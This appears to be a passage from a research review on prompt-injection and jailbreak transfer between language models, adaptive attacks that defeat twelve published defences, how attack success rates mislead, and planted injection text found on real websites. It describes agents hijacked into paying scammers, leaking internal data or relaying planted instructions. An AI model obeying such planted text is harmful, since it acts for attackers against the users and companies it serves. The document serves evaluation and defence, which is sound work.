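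Wertheizer and colleagues also trained models to encode harmful prompts differently from a reference model. The share of transferred attacks that worked on Mistral 7B fell from 36% to 1.1%. But no transferred attack succeeded on a control model that had the same training without the part that pushes representations apart. We therefore can't conclude from the experiment that reducing similarity stopped the attacks, or that shared representations cause transfer. The control model also refused many more harmless requests, so the full method is still a better defence.

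More specifically, optimised strings may transfer because models that learn to refuse in similar ways share a mechanism that one string can switch off in several of them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 strings for each of four open models. They measured how far each string moved a model's activations away from its refusal direction, the difference between its average activations for harmful and for harmless requests. A string that moved them one standard deviation further had 3.6 to 35 times the odds of working on a request it was not made for, depending on the model. The similarity in meaning between the two requests mattered little. The distance moved also helped predict which strings made for Llama 3.2 1B would work on Qwen 2.5 3B. Too few strings made for Qwen worked on Llama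 to test the reverse.

### Attacks on text, attacks on internals and shared base models

Two models can give identical answers while encoding text quite differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show what follows from this with a simple pair of networks:

f₁(x) = w · φ(x)

f₂(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

φ(x) is the first network's representation of the input x, w converts it into an output, and Q is an invertible matrix, such as a rotation. The Qs cancel, so the networks agree on every input. An attacker who changes x therefore affects both equally. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal representation, the first output changes by w·δ and the second by w·(Qδ), which are usually different. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the second change is on average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√H times the first for the most damaging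 δ. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 1.6%.

Experiments showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues attacked language models by feeding them optimised numbers in place of words. These attacks often worked on the model they were made for but mostly failed on others. Text attacks on models that also accept images transferred anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time, and tended to transfer more often between models that contained the same language model.

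This helps reconcile the results on similarity. Angell's measure depends only on which prompts are near each other, and a rotation leaves that unchanged. Two models can therefore be similar in this sense even if internal attacks built for one fail on the other. An attacker who plants an email can change only the text, so differences between GPT's and Claude's internal coordinates don't protect either model. But the derivation assumes that both models respond to all text in the same way, and doesn't explain why separately trained models would.

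Internal attacks did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned on three data sets. The cosine similarity between these versions' representations was above 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found similar inheritance with text attacks in *One Leak Away*. They optimised attack strings on several pretrained models and tested them on five fine-tuned descendants of each. Strings from a model's own ancestor consistently transferred better than strings from unrelated models. A company that fine-tunes a public model for its own agent should therefore expect to inherit some of that model's weak points.

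A common starting point does not guarantee that an attack will transfer, however. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested attack images on four models with the same initial weights and overlapping training data. The images raised a score for harmful answers to about 87.5% on the model they were made for, but from about 15% to only 40–60% on the other three.

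Attacks also seem to transfer better between models of the same family, even when neither model descends from the other. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an automated attacker trained against Qwen 2.5 7B broke that model 88% of the time and the much larger Qwen 2.5 72B 64% of the time. It broke a Llama model 45% of the time and an open OpenAI model 43% of the time. Another version, trained against a mixture of models, broke GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and two Gemini models 75–80% of the time. That was slightly more often than attackers trained against a single related open model, so training against varied models can evidently make up for not training against a related one.

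Models from the same family can also stop resembling each other when their developer changes its methods. *Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) reports nearly identical patterns of vulnerability among GPT models, with most correlations around 0.9, but Llama 3 8B was more vulnerable than the two Llama 2 models. Developers change many things at once, so comparing released models cannot show whether training text, post-training or something else made the difference.

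### One hundred and fifty models with known histories

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated some of these factors by controlling the training. They started with 75 published base models of one billion parameters each, three for each of 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text plus choices about how to filter and mix it. The three models for each recipe were pretrained with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the text. The researchers then gave each base model the same safety post-training in two separate runs, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

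Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the share of coherent answers that were not refusals, and then correlated these shares between every pair of models. Twenty answers give only a noisy estimate, which would make even identical models seem to differ, so they corrected for this:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two models' scores, estimated by comparing one half of each model's answers with the other half.

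| Two models with the same post-training recipe and | Corrected correlation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| different data recipes | 0.779 | |
| the same data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.032 |
| the same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.173 |

Sharing a run raised the correlation more than five times as much as sharing a data recipe. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the researchers also found the gap between shared and separate runs in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

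The table suggests that models may share most of their weaknesses. A correlation of 0.779 is high for models with different data recipes. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model with a different recipe, where they worked 92% as often. If so, an attacker could learn a great deal about one model by practising on another.

Some of this agreement is expected because nearly all models refuse the bluntest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. The researchers could remove this effect for 1,212 prompts that combined 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. After they subtracted the average strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, the gap between shared and separate runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Different recipes may also contain much of the same web text, and all 150 models had the same type of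 network and the same post-training recipe. The 0.779 therefore doesn't show how similar models would be if their training had nothing in common.

The other reading is that a model's particular weak points are specific to its pretraining run. The most effective of the 91 templates on one model was also the most effective on 67% of models from the same run, but on only 27% of those from another run on the same data. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, their order reversed 2% of the time on a second model from the same run and 25% of the time on a model from a separate run. The pattern of successful jailbreaks correctly matched models to their runs in all 75 cases, but it identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar run only 48% of the time.

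Even the random seed does not determine these weak points. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, data and initial weights. The resulting models correlated at only 0.844 with each other and with the original, barely more than models from different seeds. Graphics processors do not always do arithmetic in exactly the same way, and over a full training run this seems to be enough to give a model different weak points.

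Both readings are right. The models were vulnerable to many of the same kinds of attack, but the ranking of attacks and the exact prompts that worked varied from run to run. This would explain why an attacker's general strategy often transfers to another model better than a fixed prompt does.

Data recipes mattered more for how often attacks succeeded. They explained 49% of the variation between models in overall vulnerability, compared with 32% for separate runs on the same data and 19% for the order of post-training examples. Better data could therefore make a model safer on average without much changing which attacks work best against it.

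To test whether the result depended on one set of safety examples, Chang and colleagues trained the three base models from one recipe on different public safety data. The gap between shared and separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before. The effect of the run therefore persists with other data, but both models in each comparison had still learned from the same safety data, so the test doesn't measure how much of the shared vulnerability comes from shared post-training. The automated judge also missed many refusals, which raised the average compliance rate to 53%, when the corrected figure was about 28%. When the researchers labelled 1,200 answers themselves, they still found a gap of 0.156, compared with 0.203 from the judge's labels on the same answers before any correction for noise.

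### What this implies for injection in frontier agents

Common training probably contributes to shared weaknesses, but these studies support only a tentative conclusion about agents such as those built on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the models they tested were small, open or both, and nearly all the attacks were jailbreaks. Many injected requests are harmless in themselves, so the refusal direction that Ball and colleagues studied can't explain why a model obeys them. The shared fault behind injection would more likely be a failure to track who is speaking.

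The ETH Zurich experiment is the closest to a direct test with tool-using agents. Strings made for Qwen3-4B kept part of their effect on larger Qwen models but almost always failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr conclude that such strings are largely specific to one model family. The Qwen models differ in size and were pretrained separately, so something they share must have preserved part of the effect. That could be data, post-training, distillation, or a common vocabulary and prompt format. GPT-5 and Claude are also more resistant to attacks in general, which may make the family effect look larger than it is.

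There is some direct evidence that post-training affects which injections work. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B against different kinds of injection, and the copies ended up with different weak points. Chang and colleagues found almost no such divergence between models from one run, but they changed only the order of the post-training examples. Models trained against different attacks may therefore have different weaknesses, even if they were pretrained on much the same text.

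None of these experiments varied pretraining data and post-training separately and then tested agents with injections. A decisive one could use two bodies of text with no documents in common, two pretraining runs on each, and two substantially different kinds of post-training for tool use. With each kind of post-training repeated in a different order, this would give 16 models. Researchers would run the same injections many times on each, covering natural language, imitations of official format and optimised strings. They would also put the same requests in the user's own message, to set aside those that a model can't or won't carry out for anyone. For each pair of models, they could then fit

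corrected correlation = c + d·D + p·P + b·B

D is 1 if the models share pretraining text, P is 1 if they share a kind of post-training, and B is 1 if they share a pretraining run. Each is otherwise 0. A large p would mean that common post-training explains the shared weakness, and a large d would point to common text. If c were large and the others small, the same injections would still work on models with little in common. The cause could then be the strength of the attacks or similar representations that the models developed independently. The researchers could separate these two explanations by subtracting each attack's average success and checking whether the remaining agreement is greater for models with more similar representations. They could also test the effect of distillation by adding models that learn from a common teacher's answers.

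Chang and colleagues cite a figure of about 15,000 GPU-hours for one pretraining run of a seven-billion-parameter model, so the four runs would take about 60,000. A frontier developer could answer part of the question without new pretraining. It could post-train one of its existing base models in two different ways, and another base model in one of those ways. If injections transferred better between models with the same post-training than between models with the same base, the trained tendency to follow instructions would be a more likely cause of the shared weakness than the pretraining text.

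## What test scores say about agents in use

A company choosing an agent usually has little to go on except the attack success rates that developers publish, and a low rate can be a poor guide to risk. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences whose originally reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

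### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

The original evaluations had mostly used static tests, or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, programs that revised their text after seeing how the defended system responded. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Ten of the 12 defences target prompt injection:

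| Defence | What it does | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains a model to ignore instructions in a data field | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains a model to prefer the correct answer to the hijacked one | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Scan text with a separate classifier | Above 90% for each |
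| PIGuard | Scans text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |

The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks. Automated attacks got past RPO 96–98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100% of the time.

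Meta SecAlign offers the clearest comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks, because both of its scores come from AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive ones 96%. On a selected set of scenarios, human contestants as a group succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The group needed only one success from any of its several hundred members, so this doesn't show that a typical contestant was a better attacker than the program.

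These figures show that an attacker can break the defences, but not how much effort it takes. A static test may try each fixed text only once, while an adaptive attacker gets many attempts at each case, so the success rate would probably rise somewhat even if the attacker learned nothing from earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their program also had access to each filter's confidence scores, which an outsider usually can't see. None of the 12 defences limits an agent's tools or permissions, so the results don't apply to designs like CaMeL.

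Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also compare their results with earlier work on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks had failed in the same way. Those models became meaningfully robust only when they were trained against attacks optimised during training, and only to the kinds of attack included. OpenAI's training with GPT-Red follows that approach.

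Developers now run adaptive tests on their own newer models. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that makes 200 attempts in each scenario. In coding tasks without safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. The Opus 5 rate is far lower than the rates for the 12 defences, although the tests are different. Shade had also practised on the same coding scenarios with earlier models but not with Opus 5, so it had not adapted to the newer model.

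### One model, several scores

A single score also hides how much depends on where the attacker plants the text. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, a study of 950 runs in March and April 2026, Wang (2026) put a unique code in each planted text so that software could follow it from one stage of a task to the next. The agents had to summarise a document and email the summary, and the attack succeeded if the code ended up in an outgoing message. These are the results for three of the five models, all now old:

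| Where the agent met the planted text | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| In notes already stored in its memory | 12 of 12 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 36 |
| In a web page or database result | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 36 |
| In a web page that one agent summarised for another | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 3 of 20 |

DeepSeek's rate was 0% in one place and 100% in the others. The samples are small, but chance can't explain the gap, because 0 of 24 is consistent with a true rate of at most about 14%, and 8 of 8 with a true rate of at least 68%. Wang suggests that the model gives more weight to live tool results than to stored notes, though testing from the outside can't confirm this.

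DeepSeek's overall rate was 25%, including a fourth kind of attack that worked once in 28 runs. That rate depends on how many runs Wang made of each kind of attack. If each kind counted equally, the same results would give 51%.

Following the code also showed where an attack stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never sent the code out in these text-based tests. When one of them summarised a poisoned page for a second agent, it left the planted instruction out of the summary in all 40 runs, so the second agent never received it. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Haiku read it, Haiku carried out the instruction in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a model's score as the first agent in a chain may not hold when it is the second.

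Defences can fail for a similar reason, even against an attacker who doesn't try to get around them. Wang added simple versions of three defences, separately and together, and attacks on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek through web pages and tool results still succeeded every time. One defence checked the agent's outgoing requests, but the planted text arrived in the incoming results. All of these runs used one type of task, so the exact rates may not apply to others.

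Newer models also do better in some settings than in others. Anthropic's tests of three 2026 models, with reasoning switched on and without safeguards, gave these attack success rates:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.45% | 0.31% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 0.82% | 2.25% |
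| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 29.7% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection best in coding and browsing and worst in operating a computer. Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding but was eight times as easy to hijack in browsing. Professional human testers wrote the browsing attacks, so the tests differ in who wrote the attacks as well as in the agent's task. The coding score would still be a poor guide for someone buying a browser agent.

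Scores for the same model can differ even when the attacks come from the same series of contests. Using attacks from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 27.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic reported 20.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 of the attacks, while Anthropic used 1,130 that had worked on many models. The safeguards may also have differed, since Anthropic tested the model through its public service and couldn't tell which safeguards were active.

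### Repeated attempts

For Opus 5, Anthropic reports a success rate of 0.2% on a single attempt and 2.0% within 15. If the attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 0.2% would give 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0%. Two other models show the same pattern:

| Model | Single attempt | Within 15, if attempts were independent | Within 15, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
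| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Rounding can't explain the whole gap, because even if the true single-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 0.15%, independent attempts would give 2.2%. As with Claude Opus 4.5, the likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

Anthropic's computer-use test is an extreme case of risk concentrated in one scenario. Shade made 2,800 attempts on Opus 5, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 succeeded (0.54%), all in the same scenario. If the risk had been even, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. The success rate in the vulnerable scenario was 7.5%, which would give an attacker about a 69% chance of getting through in 15 independent attempts. The overall average doesn't match the rate in any scenario. A company faces a serious risk if its agent does work like that in the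 vulnerable scenario, but may face very little if the work is like that in the other 13.

Successful coding attacks were less concentrated. They made up 0.56% of attempts and occurred in 13 of 40 scenarios. If all scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about 27 would have had a successful attack. Adding probes that check tool output reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. With Mythos 5, probes lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from eight to 11. Some of that is probably chance, but a developer who published only one of the two figures could make the probes look either slightly helpful or slightly harmful.

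A score of zero needs similar care. None of the 1,290 browsing attacks on Opus 5 succeeded when it used Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which the company calls auto mode. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or 0.23% for 1,290 attempts. But the attempts were not all independent, because each of the 129 scenarios was attacked ten times. Counting scenarios instead gives a limit of 2.3%. Either limit applies only to attacks and tasks like those in the test. In August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by an independent researcher (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported success rates of 60–80% in a small sample against a product that had scored 0.00% in a commissioned test.

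### Advantages that testers have over real attackers

Test scores can also make an agent look more vulnerable than it is in use. Anthropic points out that its test attackers can practise on the exact scenarios and make many attempts, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how a company has set up its agent, and each attempt raises the risk of being caught. Arena contestants had similar advantages.

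Most tests also make sure that the agent reads the planted text. Anthropic chose its browsing scenarios for this, and in Wang's text-based tests the agent read it every time. Outside a test, the attacker has to get the text in front of an agent first:

P(harm) = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent obeys, given that it reads it) × P(harm, given that it obeys)

An attack success rate mainly estimates the second factor, the chance that an agent obeys a text once it reads it. Suppose this chance is 2%, and the text is on an obscure web page that the agent visits in one of every 10,000 tasks. The agent would obey it about twice in a million tasks. If the attacker emails the same text to an assistant that reads all incoming mail, each email has a 2% chance of working. The score is the same in both cases, but the risk is 10,000 times as high for the email assistant.

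The attacker's lack of information matters less with popular products. Anyone can subscribe to a widely used coding agent and practise attacks on their own account, where no victim will notice the failures. Custom agents with private tools are harder to practise on.

A static score is a reasonable guide to how an agent will handle known attack texts copied onto a web page. An adaptive score is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do to a particular company, but it may overstate the risk from other attackers.

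### Planted text outside tests

How often agents encounter hostile text depends on what attackers do, which no benchmark measures. The public evidence comes from flaws researchers found in real products and from searches for planted text.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, belongs to the first kind. An email from an outsider could make the assistant leak a company's internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, and no victims are known.

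In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Software first looked for well-known phrases, Google then used its Gemini model to judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and people checked the results. Most of the matches from the first step were harmless articles about prompt injection.

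Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the agent's tone. Others tried to make AI summaries include certain information or recommend their business, or told agents to stay away. One site had text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of texts aimed at stealing data and several that told an agent to delete the user's files. It considered these crude and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. Google did not report that any agent had obeyed any of these instructions.

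The number of malicious texts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the actual increase could be small. The search would also have missed texts with unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and private email, where a targeted attack would be more likely.

The same week, the security company Forcepoint reported its own findings in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten texts from live websites. Their aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing keys to paid software services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint's monitoring also looked for familiar phrases, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports, so it probably misses some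 of the same attacks as Google's search. The ten texts are evidence of intent, but they don't show that anyone was harmed.

By July there was clearer evidence of attackers trying to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used a fake software documentation page, which contained instructions for coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other promoted a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for agents to treat it as the genuine site.

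Zscaler ran its own agent on these pages with 26 models. Four of them (about 15%), including versions of Llama and Gemini, made the payment, although nobody had tailored the scam page to a particular model. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the false DeBank site legitimate, but only when they had no link to the real one for comparison. The pages were real, but the payments happened only in Zscaler's closed test environment, and Mascellino mentions no victims.

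In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. This is a sign of interest, but it doesn't show that the attacks have caused harm. Public reports from October to early December 2026 do not appear to include a confirmed loss from indirect prompt injection. That is weak evidence that no losses occurred, because a hijacked agent may hide what it did and a company may not disclose an attack.

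The small number of known victims also does not show that agents resist attacks well, because it may only reflect how few hostile texts have reached them. Google's findings suggest that such texts have been fairly rare and crude. Google expects their number and quality to rise, since agents are becoming more valuable targets and criminals can use their own agents to automate attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins to study systematically how common planted web instructions are and what they are for.

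### What a useful score would state

Readers could judge a published attack success rate much better if it came with the following:

- **The system.** The exact model version, the agent software and the safeguards, with results for the model alone and for the product that customers use.
- **The entry points.** Separate results for email, web pages, files, stored memory and messages from other agents. Wang also wants results for each stage of a task, to show whether an agent ignored the planted text or merely passed it on.
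- **The attacker.** Whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, which model the attacker practised on, what it could see and how much computing power it used.
- **The attempts.** The number of attempts per scenario, the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that broke, with a description of the ones that did.
- **The definition of success.** Whether the agent had to hide its action, and whether a program or a language model judged the result. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool model judges too, and they checked their own successes by hand.
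- **The cost.** How many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, and how often its safeguards raise a false alarm.

Changing one of these factors at a time would show which ones matter. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes an adaptive method of this kind, based on a study of 14 models.

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 already provides much of this, including attempts, scenarios and results with and without safeguards, but outsiders still have trouble checking such figures. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that nobody outside the company could reproduce several of that card's strongest results, because they depended on internal tests, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It also criticised Anthropic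 for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection under a headline that sounded reassuring.

Publishing every attack would let outsiders repeat a test, but it would also give attackers methods to use and developers a fixed set of attacks to train against. A developer could instead give independent testers access to the finished product and let them publish what they find. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defences work, so that a low score isn't due to the testers' ignorance. They also caution that no such test can prove a defence secure. The strongest result a test can give is that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed.
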